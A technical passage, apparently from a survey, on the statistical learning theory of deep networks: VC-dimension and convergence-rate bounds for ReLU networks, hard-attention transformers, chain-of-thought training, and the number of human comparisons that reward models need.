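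Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected very deep neural network regression estimates*, obtained the optimal exponent for fully connected networks without sparsity. Their wide networks have width N, about N² parameters per layer and an approximation error of N^(−2s/q), so the additional connections are no longer wasted. They proved a similar result for networks of fixed width and growing depth. In 2023, Yuling Jiao and colleagues used the pseudodimension bound to show that the constant in front of the rate need only grow as a power of q, whereas earlier constants could grow exponentially. Nagler has now removed the logarithms for ReLU networks, for every smoothness and any number of inputs. The proof counts networks with bounded weights directly, because the huge weights in some earlier constructions would make the count too large.

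The same arguments also apply to differential equations. Tepakbong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *H^2(Ω) A Priori Error Bounds for Boundary-Adapted PINNs Solving Elliptic Dirichlet Problems*, train networks to satisfy an equation at n random points. The equation contains second derivatives, so they bound the VC dimension of the derivatives of networks with squared ReLU or tanh units. For one hidden layer of squared ReLUs, the squared error, including the errors in the first and second derivatives, is of order n^(−2γ/(2γ+q)), up to logarithms, where γ is the smaller of r − 2 and (q + 1)/2, and r measures the smoothness of the problem. This is the regression rate with γ in place of s. The VC bounds hold for weights of any size, so the result does not require limits on the weights during training.

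### Functions with simpler structure

The curse of dimensionality is weaker if f₀ is a composition of functions that each depend on only a few variables. The simplest case is an additive function,

f₀(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_q(x_q).

A network can approximate each part separately, as a function of one variable. The error is then of order n^(−2s/(2s+1)), up to logarithms. With s = 2, halving the error takes 2.4 times as much data for any number of inputs, although more inputs increase the constant.

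Schmidt-Hieber extended this to compositions with several stages. A stage whose functions have t variables and smoothness s contributes an error of order n^(−2s/(2s+t)), and the stage whose error shrinks most slowly determines the overall rate. If a later function is Lipschitz, it increases an earlier error by at most a constant factor. If it has smoothness b below 1, it can turn a small error δ into one of order δ^b, so s·b replaces s in the earlier stage's rate.

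For example, nine functions of two variables can combine ten inputs in pairs, like the matches of a knockout tournament. If each function has smoothness 2, the error is of order n^(−2/3), and halving it takes 2.8 times as much data instead of 11 times as much. We don't need to know which inputs belong together, because the class of sparse networks contains good approximations for every such arrangement, and least squares selects among them. We can choose the depth knowing only upper bounds on s and t.

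Some methods do not benefit from such structure. Wavelet estimators, for example, combine short waves from a fixed set with different positions and scales. For functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x_q), Schmidt-Hieber proved that these estimators cannot converge faster than n^(−2s/(2s+q)), while networks reach n^(−2s/(2s+1)) up to logarithmic factors.

Different kinds of network can have this benefit. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a spline function on each connection, became popular partly because their error can fall at a rate that does not depend on q. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the choice of target functions, since ordinary networks can also have such rates on functions built from pieces with few variables. In their experiments, Kolmogorov–Arnold networks did much better than ordinary ones when each nonlinear part of the target depended on a single input. When the parts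 mixed several inputs, the advantage could shrink sharply, and with few parameters the ordinary networks often did better.

Structure in the inputs also helps. If the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension d inside the q-dimensional cube, only the grid cells that the surface passes through matter, and there are about m^d of them instead of m^q. Jiao and colleagues proved rates that depend mainly on d, even if the data lie only close to such a surface. All these results assume that the data have some structure. Schmidt-Hieber considers it conceivable that many problems on which networks do well have such structure.

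### When the smoothness is unknown

The best network size depends on s, which the statistician rarely knows. A common solution is cross-validation, which fits networks of several sizes on part of the data and compares them on the rest. Ai, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare*, proved that this works for rules that decide who should enter a programme such as job training. Such a rule is a 0/1 function of a person's characteristics, so the VC dimension applies directly. Under their conditions on the estimates, the welfare lost by estimating the best rule in a class is at most of order √(V/n).

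One cross-validation procedure takes a sequence of ever larger classes, which could be networks of increasing size. It splits the data into several parts. For each class, it learns a rule on all but one part, tests it on the part left out, and averages the results over the parts. It then subtracts a small penalty, (log j)/√n for the jth class, and selects the class with the highest score. The expected welfare loss is at most that of the best trade-off between class size and estimation error, plus this penalty and a term of order 1/√n. One can use the procedure without knowing how well any of the classes approximates the ideal rule. It keeps a rule learned during cross-validation, because the guarantee may fail if one refits the selected class on all the data.

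## Transformers: the effect of context length

A transformer reads a sequence of T tokens, each represented by a vector, and applies the same weights at every position. Its number of parameters therefore doesn't depend on T, and one might expect the same of the number of training examples it needs. Yang and colleagues proved that T does matter in a simplified transformer, but only through a logarithm. With W parameters and L blocks, its VC dimension is

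O(LW log(TW)),

and some transformers of that size reach the order LW log(TW/L). These are the bounds for ReLU networks with an additional factor of T inside the logarithm.

### Soft and hard attention

Each block has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a small ReLU network, which processes each position separately. The attention step computes three vectors for each position, called the query, key and value, whose entries are weighted sums of the position's inputs. It then scores the position itself and every earlier one by taking the dot product of the current position's query with the other's key. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives weights that add up to 1. The current position receives the weighted average of the values. A block usually has several attention heads, which do this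 in parallel with different parameters. A position encoding, which is a vector added to each token's vector, marks the token's position.

Softmax gives three positions with scores 2, 1 and 0 weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the top weight above 0.9999. Hard attention is the limit as this multiplier grows, where only the positions with the highest score get any weight and tied positions share it equally. Yang and colleagues use hard attention in place of softmax. The sign of a weighted sum at the last position gives the label, and a reward model built on a transformer can use the value of such a sum as its score.

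Earlier bounds assumed weights of limited size. In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2022), Edelman, Goel and colleagues obtained sample sizes that grow only as log T. Jacob Trauger and Ambuj Tewari removed the dependence on T in 2023, but their bound grows exponentially with depth. Edelman and colleagues also gave a lower bound of order log T for weights of any size, which holds even when the number of parameters is fixed. This left open whether log T multiplies the other factors or is only added to them, in which case a term of about 20 would be negligible in a VC dimension in the billions.

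### Comparing attention scores

The proof of the upper bound extends the layer-by-layer counting argument for ReLU networks. We again fix v inputs and divide the weight space into regions where the outputs are polynomials in the weights, but now we proceed one block at a time.

1. Suppose the vectors entering a block are polynomials in the weights. The queries and keys are then polynomials too, and so is the difference between any two scores.
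2. The sign of this difference shows which of the two positions scores higher, or that they tie. Cutting along the signs of all differences fixes where every position attends. The attention weights are now constants such as 1 or 1/2, so the vectors leaving the attention step are again polynomials.
3. The signs of the sums entering the ReLUs cut the regions further, as in an ordinary network. There are T times as many of these sums, because the ReLU network runs at every position.

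With three tokens, a head compares no scores at the first position, one pair at the second and three pairs at the third. With T tokens, it makes (T³ − T)/6 comparisons per input. A block has at most on the order of W heads, so it makes at most on the order of WT³ comparisons per input.

Warren's bound raises the number of polynomials to the power W, so a factor of T³ in that number adds only 3W·log T to the logarithm of the number of regions in each block, or 3LW·log T over L blocks. The degree of the polynomials adds little. If the ReLU network in each block has one hidden layer, the degree of the vectors' entries rises by three per block, so its logarithm is of order log L.

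### From 1,000 tokens to 1,000,000

For a transformer with 100 million parameters and 12 blocks, each with 12 heads and 3,000 hidden ReLUs, we can multiply the counts for all blocks and solve for the largest possible v, as for ReLU networks.

| | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per head and input | 167 million | 1.67 × 10¹⁷ |
| Base-2 logarithm of that number | 27.3 | 57.2 |
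| Upper bound on the VC dimension | 107 billion | 157 billion |

When the context becomes a thousand times as long, the number of comparisons grows by a factor of a billion, but the bound rises by only 46%. The sample sizes it implies rise by about the same percentage.

### Looking up labels in the context

For the lower bound, Yang and colleagues store labels in the weights, as in the ReLU constructions. A ReLU network that reads r digits at a time needs 2^r detectors, each with its own parameters. A transformer can use the entries of its context in place of these detectors, without adding parameters.

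Suppose two inputs have five tokens each, with the first four positions numbered 0 to 3. In binary, these numbers are 00, 01, 10 and 11, which are all the possible labellings of two inputs. The first input contains the first digit of each number (0, 0, 1, 1), and the second contains the second digit (0, 1, 0, 1). To label the inputs 1 and 0, we store the address r = 2 in the weights, because 2 is 10 in binary. The attention score of position t is 2rt − t², which is largest for the t closest to r. For r = 2, the four scores are 0, 3, 4 and 3, so the last token attends to position 2 and reads the correct digit for either input.

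A single weight can hold one address for each block, written in base 2T (base 10 in this example). After each lookup, the ReLU network subtracts the address it just used and multiplies the remainder by 2T. With three blocks, the stored number 2.13 gives the following steps.

| Block | Current number | Nearest position | Labels | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13 | 2 | 10 | 10 × 0.13 = 1.3 |
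| 2 | 1.3 | 1 | 01 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

The fractional part is always below 1/2, so the nearest position is the right one. The input also specifies which stored number to use and which block's digit to return. One stored number therefore provides about L·log₂ T labels, and a constant share of the parameters can be stored numbers, which gives a term of order LW log T. The remaining term, LW log(W/L), comes from the ReLU networks of Bartlett and colleagues. A transformer can simulate these networks if its last token attends only to itself.

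Each lookup provides 9 labels at T = 1,000 and 19 at T = 1,000,000, so this part of the lower bound roughly doubles. With 12 blocks, each stored number needs about 130 bits at the shorter context length and 250 at the longer. The context entries contain numbers as large as T². Limits on the size of inputs and weights would rule these out for large T, so norm-based bounds can be independent of T without contradicting this result. The construction also uses a context that lists all possible labellings, which ordinary text doesn't contain.

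### Training on reasoning traces

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. It generates T′ tokens one at a time and appends each to the context before predicting the next. The generated tokens form the trace, and the last one is the answer. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025), each training example contains a prompt and its full trace, but the model is tested only on its answer. The paper assumes that some setting of the weights generates all the traces correctly.

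The usual way to learn from such data is teacher forcing, which means choosing weights that predict every token of the training traces from the correct tokens before it. Yang and colleagues use two dimensions to show that, for transformers, no other method needs substantially fewer examples in the worst case, even one that allows a different line of reasoning to the same answer.

- The trace shattering dimension is the size of the largest set of prompts, each with a reference trace, such that for every subset some weights reproduce the reference traces on exactly that subset. It is the VC dimension of the functions that check whether a generated trace matches a given one, and it limits how many examples teacher forcing needs.
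- The answer shattering dimension is the size of the largest set of prompts on which the weights can produce every pattern of answers without changing any other token of the traces. Every learning method needs at least on the order of this dimension divided by ε examples.

The lower bound holds because the reasoning on such a set gives no information about the answers. Each training example therefore provides only the answer to its own prompt, so the usual lower bound for ordinary labels applies.

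For the upper bound, a trace is a series of T′ single predictions, each from a context of fewer than T + T′ tokens. This multiplies the number of polynomials by at most another factor of T′, which again appears inside the logarithm. The trace shattering dimension is therefore O(LW log((T + T′)W)), as long as the vocabulary is no larger than a power of W.

The matching construction uses prompts that are too short to contain a list of labellings, so the transformer writes the list itself. For ten prompts of five tokens each, it first counts down from the number in the prompt to zero, which marks the digit it will need later. It then writes all 1,024 ten-digit binary numbers in order. One weight stores the number of a row in this list but has no effect until the last step, when the transformer looks up the marked digit in that row. All 1,024 settings of this weight produce the same trace apart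 from the answer, and together they give every labelling of the ten prompts. The trace has 11,317 tokens. Storing many row numbers and chaining the lookups across blocks raises the answer shattering dimension to order LW log(T + T′).

Teacher forcing is therefore optimal for transformers, up to a factor of log(1/ε), when traces are very long. The proof of the full lower bound, which has W/L inside the logarithm, requires T′ to be at least of order LW log(W/L). This is billions of tokens for the transformer with 100 million parameters. For shorter traces, the construction still gives a lower bound with a factor of log(T + T′), while the upper bound has log((T + T′)W). With a million tokens and 100 billion parameters, these logarithms differ by a factor of less than 3.

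Teacher forcing is not optimal for every class of models, however. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that, with two possible tokens and full traces, any class of finite VC dimension can be learned from a number of examples that does not depend on T′. But choosing a single model that fits all the training traces can require log T′ times as many examples, for some classes and some choices among the models that fit. For transformers, even the smaller number depends on length, because the VC dimension itself grows with the context.

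Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, avoid this factor by training several models on random resamples of the data and choosing each token by majority vote. A single model has to be right at every step, but the vote only needs most models to be right at each step, even if different models fail at different steps. For a trace of a million tokens and a 1% chance of failure, 28 models are enough. With two possible tokens, the number of examples has the optimal order (V + log(1/δ))/ε, although the constant in the proof is more than 87,000.

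If the training data contain only prompts and answers, the dependence on T′ can be much stronger. Altabaa and colleagues report that essentially any growth rate between constant and linear can occur, depending on the class. Yang and colleagues leave the rate for transformers open.

### Softmax and other standard components

This proof doesn't apply to softmax attention, which language models normally use, because exponentials of the weights are not polynomials. The softmax of two scores z and 0 gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is a sigmoid. Softmax transformers therefore have the same difficulties as sigmoidal networks, for which the known upper and lower bounds are far apart. Yang and colleagues know of no upper bound better than a power of T.

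Dooley and colleagues obtained their bound of order T⁴ for fixed softmax architectures, where T is the context length, by counting exponentials. Each head computes one exponential for every pair of positions, which gives on the order of T² in total. The logarithm of Khovanskii's bound on the number of regions grows with the square of the number of exponentials. When T rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the softmax bound grows by a factor of 10¹², while the bound for hard attention grows by a factor of 1.46.

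The true growth could be much slower. Dooley and colleagues' lower bound of order T uses a different position encoding for each labelling, which amounts to adding at least T adjustable parameters. The bound therefore doesn't rule out logarithmic growth when the encoding is fixed.

The T⁴ bound still implies that no fixed softmax transformer architecture can compute every function, even with weights of unlimited precision. The functions that depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs in the input shatter a set of inputs whose size is of order T⁵, which is more than any such architecture can shatter once T is large.

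Other standard components cause smaller problems for the hard-attention bound. Many language models use gated activations, which multiply one weighted sum by an activation of another. Even with ReLU gates, the degree of the polynomials can double in every block, which adds another factor of L to the bound. Yang and colleagues exclude layer normalisation, which rescales each vector using a division and a square root, whereas Dooley and colleagues' bound allows it. A fixed position encoding adds no parameters to the hard-attention bound, but a learned one with 768 numbers per position would add 768 million for a context of a million tokens.

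All these bounds assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. If each weight has 16 bits, the bound from counting bits applies even with softmax, gates and layer normalisation. The transformer with 100 million parameters then has a VC dimension of at most 1.6 billion at any context length, provided its position encoding is fixed. The large gap for softmax attention therefore matters only if the weights are much more precise than in practice.

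## How many comparisons a deep reward model needs

A reward model scores responses to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train a language model towards better responses, or to choose the best of several it has written. People find it hard to score many responses consistently on a numerical scale, so developers usually show them two responses to the same prompt and ask which they prefer.

To turn these choices into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, a person prefers y to y′ with probability

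1/(1 + e^(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

The modelled probability that a person prefers one response to another is 50% if their rewards are equal, 73% if the first response's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising the average of ln(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other one. When two rewards differ by 2, the loss is 0.13 if the person preferred the response with the higher reward and 2.13 if not. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither.

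### The capacity of a comparator

Every reward model induces a comparator, the 0/1 function that labels a pair of responses 1 if the first scores higher and 0 otherwise. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on the number of comparisons in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*. The bound depends on the VC dimension of these comparators, which they assume is finite but do not calculate. For ReLU networks, its order of growth follows from the proofs of Bartlett and colleagues. Their paper does not discuss comparators, so this report derives the two bounds below from those proofs.

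For the upper bound, fix n pairs of responses. Each pair takes two passes through the network, so the layer-by-layer count runs on 2n inputs. But both passes use the same weights, so the number of variables is still W. Inside each region of the weight space, the two rewards are polynomials of degree at most L, and so is their difference, whose sign gives the label. The only change to the explicit bound is a factor of 2 inside the logarithms:

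V ≤ L + S·log₂(8eR·log₂(4eR)).

For the network with 21,401 parameters, the bound rises from 893,000 to 954,000, or 7%. The comparator's VC dimension is therefore still O(WL log W). Using a separate network for each response would double the number of parameters and roughly double the bound.

For the lower bound, we use the storage network, where the first part of an input selects a stored weight and the second part selects one of that weight's digits. If the second part is all zeros, it selects no digit and the network outputs 0. We treat the first part as the prompt and the second as the response, and compare each response with an all-zero response to the same prompt. The comparator outputs 1 exactly when the stored digit is 1, so it shatters as many pairs as the network shatters points. For example, the storage network with 1,266 parameters gives a comparator that shatters at least 8,000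 pairs. The largest VC dimension of a comparator is therefore at least of order WL log(W/L), as for ordinary classifiers.

Xie and colleagues compare sequences of robot movements instead of texts, and a sequence's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards. Comparing two 50-step sequences takes 100 passes through the network, but this factor is again inside the logarithm. For a network like theirs, with six inputs and three hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, the bound is 6.3 million for comparisons of single steps and 8.4 million for sequences of 50 steps. This calculation leaves out the tanh they apply to each step's reward, because a sum of tanh values is not a polynomial.

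The general sample complexity theorems also apply to comparisons, with the same large constants. For the network with 21,401 parameters, the ghost-sample inequality requires about 37 billion comparisons, slightly more than the 35 billion labelled examples it required before.

These numbers assume that the pairs come at random from a fixed distribution. Xie and colleagues choose them instead. Their method keeps all reward functions that agree with every answer so far, and asks only about pairs on which the remaining functions disagree. If people never make mistakes, the number of comparisons is at most of order

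ζ·(V log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ))·log(1/ε),

where ζ, the disagreement coefficient, measures how quickly the share of disputed pairs shrinks as the remaining functions become more accurate. If ζ stays fixed, reducing the error from 5% to 0.5% takes less than twice as many comparisons, compared with about ten times as many for random pairs. For some classes, however, ζ grows in proportion to 1/ε, which removes the advantage. A single wrong answer also eliminates the true reward function for good. Xie and colleagues therefore use a more cautious version that tolerates a set share of disagreements in each batch of answers.

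### Frozen weights

Reward models for text usually start from a pretrained language model, with a new output unit that computes the score. If training changes only some of the weights, the others are constants in the polynomials and do not count as variables.

In the simplest case, training changes only the output unit, or linear head. The frozen part of the network turns each prompt and response into k numbers, called features, and the head computes a weighted sum of them plus a bias. This sum changes sign across a flat boundary in the k-dimensional feature space, so the argument for lines in the plane gives a VC dimension of k + 1, as long as no combination of the features is constant. Adding thresholds does not change the argument, so the pseudodimension is also k + 1. In a comparator the bias cancels, so its VC dimension is at most k, however large the frozen network is.

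For the network with 21,401 parameters, freezing the early layers has the following effect.

| Trainable part | Trainable parameters | Bound on the comparator's VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| All four layers | 21,401 | 954,000 |
| Last hidden layer and output unit | 10,201 | 293,000 |
| Output unit only | 101 | 100 |

Training only the last two layers trains nearly half of the parameters, but the bound is less than a third of the bound for training every layer. This is because the bound also grows with depth, which is counted only from the first trainable layer.

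Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao analysed linear rewards on fixed features in 2023. With k features and n comparisons, the squared error of the estimated reward differences on pairs like those in the data is of order k/n, so halving it takes twice as many comparisons. They also showed that choosing the response with the highest estimated reward can fail if some responses hardly appear in the comparisons. Their rate assumes that the true reward is linear in the chosen features. If it is not, some error remains however many comparisons there are.

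### Rewards that are smooth but otherwise unknown

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of linearity. There is a fixed list of m possible responses. A prompt is a point with q coordinates between 0 and 1, and for each response the true reward is a bounded function of the prompt with smoothness s. People choose according to a known model, which can be Bradley-Terry, a similar model based on the normal distribution, or a model that allows ties. The rewards of all responses to a prompt add up to zero, which fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to all of them. The theorem applies to the ReLU network that makes the observed choices most likely, and does not cover whether gradient descent finds it.

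As in regression, the error has two parts. The first is the largest gap, over all networks in the class, between the average log-likelihood on the data and its expected value. It is at most of order

√(m·WL·log(…)/n),

where the logarithm depends mainly on the width. The product WL also appears in the pseudodimension bound, but Luo and colleagues obtain it from a covering number for networks with weights between −1 and 1. As in the proof of the spectral norm bound, later layers can magnify an error in a weight, here by a factor of up to the width each, so the list of networks needs each of the W weights to about L·log(width) digits.

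The second part is the approximation error. By Jiao and colleagues' constructions, it is of order (NL)^(−2s/q) for width N and depth L, up to logarithms. With a fixed width and a depth of order n^(q/(2q+4s)), both parts are of order n^(−s/(2s+q)). The squared error of the estimated reward is then bounded by the same order, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on which responses people compared.

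For s = 2 and q = 10, the bound falls as n^(−1/7), so halving it takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many comparisons. At the regression rate, n^(−2s/(2s+q)), halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data. The slower rate comes from two steps in the proof. First, the proof uses the largest gap over the whole class, which is of order √(WL/n), whereas localisation in regression gives WL/n. Second, the approximation error enters the bound unsquared, although the expected log-likelihood is flat near its maximum, so a small error in the reward lowers it only by about the square of that error.

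Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, reach the regression rate with the same width and depth in a related model. Their main example is tennis, where a player's score is the sum of a fixed strength and a network's output for circumstances such as age. For pairwise comparisons, the squared error of the network's part is of order

n^(−2s/(2s+q)) + (number of players)/n,

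up to logarithms. The second term is the price of estimating one strength per player, and no method can avoid it. The weights may grow as a power of n, which also removes a weakness of the 2025 proof, whose approximation step sets no limit on the weights while its covering number does. But the result requires the circumstances to be independent from one comparison to the next, and it does not cover the 2025 model with its separate reward function for each response.

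### From errors in the reward to bad choices

A reward model can be inaccurate and still rank the best response first, so Luo and colleagues' 2025 paper also bounds the regret, the average true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward. Without further assumptions, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the squared error. Halving the bound therefore requires halving the squared error three times, which takes 128³, or about 2 million, times as many comparisons.

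Most of this factor is avoidable. The chosen response has the highest estimated reward, so its true reward can fall short of the best response's by at most the combined error in their two estimates. The average regret is therefore at most √2 times the square root of the squared error. With a square root instead of a cube root, halving the regret takes 128² = 16,384 times as many comparisons.

Clear preferences help further. For a number α between 0 and 1 and some constant c, the margin condition of Luo and colleagues limits the share of prompts on which the best response beats any given alternative with probability at most 1/2 + t. This share must be at most c·t^(α/(1−α)). When α is close to 1, the choice is nearly a coin toss on very few prompts. If there are two responses and the better one's winning probability is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across prompts, the condition holds with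 α = 1/2 and c = 2. Under the margin condition, the regret is at most of order (squared error)^(1/(3−2α)). The table shows the factor by which the number of comparisons must grow to halve each bound, for s = 2 and q = 10.

| Quantity to halve | With the 2025 error bound | At the regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 128 | 11 |
| Regret, cube-root bound | 2.1 million | 1,448 |
| Regret, square-root bound | 16,384 | 128 |
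| Regret, margin condition with α = 1/2 | 16,384 | 128 |
| Regret, margin condition with α close to 1 | 128 | 11 |

The theorem with the margin condition therefore improves on the simple square-root argument only if α is above 1/2.

Very clear preferences make the size of a reward difference hard to estimate. If people choose one response 99.99% of the time, their choices give little information about whether its reward is higher by 9 or by 12. For this reason, the error bound contains the inverse of the curvature of the log-likelihood. In the Bradley-Terry model, this curvature is 0.105 at a reward difference of 2 but only 0.00005 at a difference of 10. The constant in the bound therefore grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, even if the ranking of the responses is easy to learn.

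### Which responses people compare

The coverage factor is based on a graph in which each response is a point and each comparison is an edge. Suppose there are four responses, and people compare the first with the second and the second with the third 500 times each, but the third with the fourth only once. The reward of the fourth response then depends on a single choice, however often the others are compared. Luo and colleagues measure how well the comparisons connect the responses by the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which is close to zero when the graph is nearly disconnected. The error bound is multiplied by the inverse of this eigenvalue, which is about 750 in the example. If people compare all six pairs equally often, the factor is 1.5.

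This condition is hard to apply to language models. The inverse eigenvalue is at least (m − 1)/2, and the bound contains another factor of √m, so with m = 100 possible responses their product is at least 495. A language model can write vastly more than 100 responses and rarely writes the same long one twice, so a realistic theory would have to treat the response as part of the input and assume that similar responses have similar rewards.

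The networks in the theorem are also far larger than those used in practice. For s = 2, q = 10 and 16,384 comparisons, the formulas give a width of 1,026,000 and a depth of 48,384, or about 50 quadrillion parameters.

### Two experiments

Luo and colleagues also trained much smaller networks on simulated comparisons. Each prompt was ten random numbers, and there were two possible responses. The true reward of one response was a sine function of a weighted sum of the sines of these numbers, and the other response had the opposite reward.

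The first experiment used networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13, each trained on 16,384 comparisons, and repeated every configuration 50 times. Regret fell at first as the networks became wider and deeper, then rose again. Many different shapes between these extremes came close to the lowest regret, so a developer would not need to know how smooth the reward is to choose a good size.

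The second experiment used networks of depth 4 and width 64 and made some preferences ambiguous. The researchers altered between 10% and 80% of the training comparisons, replacing the true probability of preferring the first response with a random number between 40% and 60%. They measured the regret on unaltered data. The more comparisons they altered, the higher the regret and the more it varied between repetitions. Two other reward functions gave similar results in both experiments.

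The results move in the direction the theory predicts, but they do not test its rates, because the number of training comparisons was the same throughout. The reward also depends on the ten numbers only through one weighted sum, and such functions are much easier to learn than general smooth functions. In the second experiment, the effect of ambiguity is hard to separate from that of having less information. With 80% of the comparisons altered, only about 3,300 informative ones remain, and deleting the altered ones would presumably also raise the regret.

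### If the reward depends on a few features

The rates improve greatly if the reward depends on a small number of features of the prompt and response. In *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) assume that the reward is a smooth function of t features, each a smooth function of the input. In their model, people choose between two options and a fixed third option with zero reward. The squared error of a ReLU network of suitable size is then of order n^(−s/(s+t)), up to logarithmic factors. With s = 2 and t = 2, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, regardless of the number of inputs. Li and colleagues use this to explain why a small set of human comparisons can be enough to fine-tune a large model.

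But the rate cannot hold for all features that the theorem's assumption allows. If there is only one feature and the reward equals it, the reward can be any smooth function of all q inputs. Charles Stone's limit for regression then applies, because a comparison is no more informative than a bounded number of noisy measurements. For s = 2 and q = 10, that limit is n^(−2/7), while the theorem gives n^(−2/3). The explanation therefore works only if the features are already known or are much easier to learn than the reward, as one would hope after pretraining.

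### Finding one good response

A learner can choose a good response without knowing the reward of every response. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, August 2026) studies this task for binary rewards, where each response is either good or bad. For nearly every prompt, the language model writes a good response with probability at least γ. The training data contain n prompts, each with c responses labeled good or bad. For a new prompt, the learner sees c new responses and has to choose a good one.

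The number of training examples needed depends on the alignment dimension of the class of reward functions. This is the size of the largest set of response pairs for which, whichever response is chosen from each pair, some reward function in the class labels all the chosen responses good and all the others bad. The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and several pairs may share a prompt. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the task is learnable for all distributions if and only if the alignment dimension is finite.

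For binary rewards, the alignment dimension is at most the VC dimension. The class can label the second responses from the pairs in the collection good or bad in every pattern, because each pattern corresponds to one choice from each pair. These responses are all distinct, since a second response shared by two pairs would have to be both good and bad in some patterns. The class therefore shatters them.

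The alignment dimension can be much smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose each of infinitely many prompts has two responses, A and B. A is always good, while B can be good or bad independently for each prompt. The VC dimension is infinite because of B, but the alignment dimension is zero because no reward function prefers B to A. Without any training data, a learner can choose A whenever it is a candidate and B otherwise. Fitting a reward function to the labels can fail here, because a function that fits the data may label B good for every new prompt, and the learner may then choose B when it is bad.

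Their general method learns a comparator instead and runs a tournament. It trains on pairs with one good and one bad response, then compares all pairs of candidates for the new prompt and chooses the one with the most wins. If the comparator is right about every pair of a good and a bad response, each good response beats all the bad ones. A bad response can beat only the other bad ones, so it has at least one win fewer. Up to logarithms, the method needs on the order of

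c²·(A + log(1/δ))/ε

training prompts, where A is the alignment dimension and c is at least (1/γ)·ln(2/ε). With γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.05, eight candidates are enough and c²/ε is 1,280. In the other direction, no method works for all distributions with fewer than A/(4c²) prompts, or A/256 in this example. The best dependence on c and ε is still open.

For ReLU networks without further restrictions, the alignment dimension is not much smaller than the VC dimension. In the storage network, we can divide the digits of each stored weight into pairs and store opposite labels in the two digits of a pair. If each stored weight is a prompt and each digit position a response, the network realises every pattern of preferences on a set of pairs half as large as the set of points it shatters. The alignment dimension can therefore explain small sample sizes only if the class of plausible rewards is much more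 limited than the class of all networks. The theorem also assumes that responses are labelled good or bad without error. Hanneke and colleagues leave open its extension to real-valued rewards and human preferences.

The number of training examples needed can also depend on the length of the responses. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models trained on responses with binary scores instead of comparisons. Each reward function comes from a next-token predictor and accepts a response if its last token matches that of the response the predictor would have generated itself. The VC dimension of these reward functions can grow in proportion to the length of the response. For predictors with a VC dimension of 1,000 and responses of 1,000 tokens, a reward model trained on fewer than 500,000 scored responses can still pick a poor response,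 however many candidates it chooses from. If the reward function checks every token, the number of scored responses needed grows only with the logarithm of the length.

### Real reward models

Published reward models have far more parameters than comparisons to train on. The reward model for InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, had 6 billion parameters. For its training data, people ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons, but these are not independent, so the number of prompts is closer to the sample size n in the theorems.

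Recent data sets are much larger. Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) is a family of reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million comparisons. People checked some of the labels, and language models used these to label and filter the rest. WorldPM (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and academic collaborators, used about 15 million comparisons from public forums to train models with up to 72 billion parameters. The largest Skywork model has about 300 parameters per comparison, and the largest WorldPM model has about 4,800.

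If training can set all 8 billion parameters freely, at 16 bits each, the worst-case bound for finite classes requires about 18 trillion comparisons to guarantee that every training error is within 0.05 of the true error. This is nearly 700,000 times as many as Skywork used. If training sets only a linear head on 4,096 frozen features, again at 16 bits per weight, the same guarantee requires about 9 million comparisons.

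| | Bits that training can set | Comparisons required | Comparisons available |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights of an 8-billion-parameter model | 128 billion | 18 trillion | 26 million |
| Linear head on 4,096 frozen features | 65,536 | 9.1 million | 26 million |

The available data would therefore be enough for the linear head. Developers usually train the other weights as well, but the argument about short descriptions can cover this case. The pretrained weights are fixed before anyone collects the comparisons, so the description only has to include the change that training makes to them. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points with probability 95% from 26 million independent comparisons, the description of this change must fit in about 187,000 bits (23 kilobytes), which is enough for about 11,700 16-bit numbers.

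There is some evidence that such small changes can be enough. In 2020, Armen Aghajanyan, Luke Zettlemoyer and Sonal Gupta fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. They restricted training to 200 random directions in the space of all weights and still reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Judging which of two long answers is better may take many more directions. To get a bound for a particular reward model, someone would have to train it with this kind of restriction, or compress the change after training, and then measure its accuracy.

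Pretraining could thus explain why millions of comparisons are enough even though the worst-case count is in the trillions. It may provide features in which human preferences have a simple form, but the theory does not predict which preferences will. In the WorldPM experiments, larger models and more data steadily improved detection of answers that only look good, but accuracy on subjective preferences showed no such trend.

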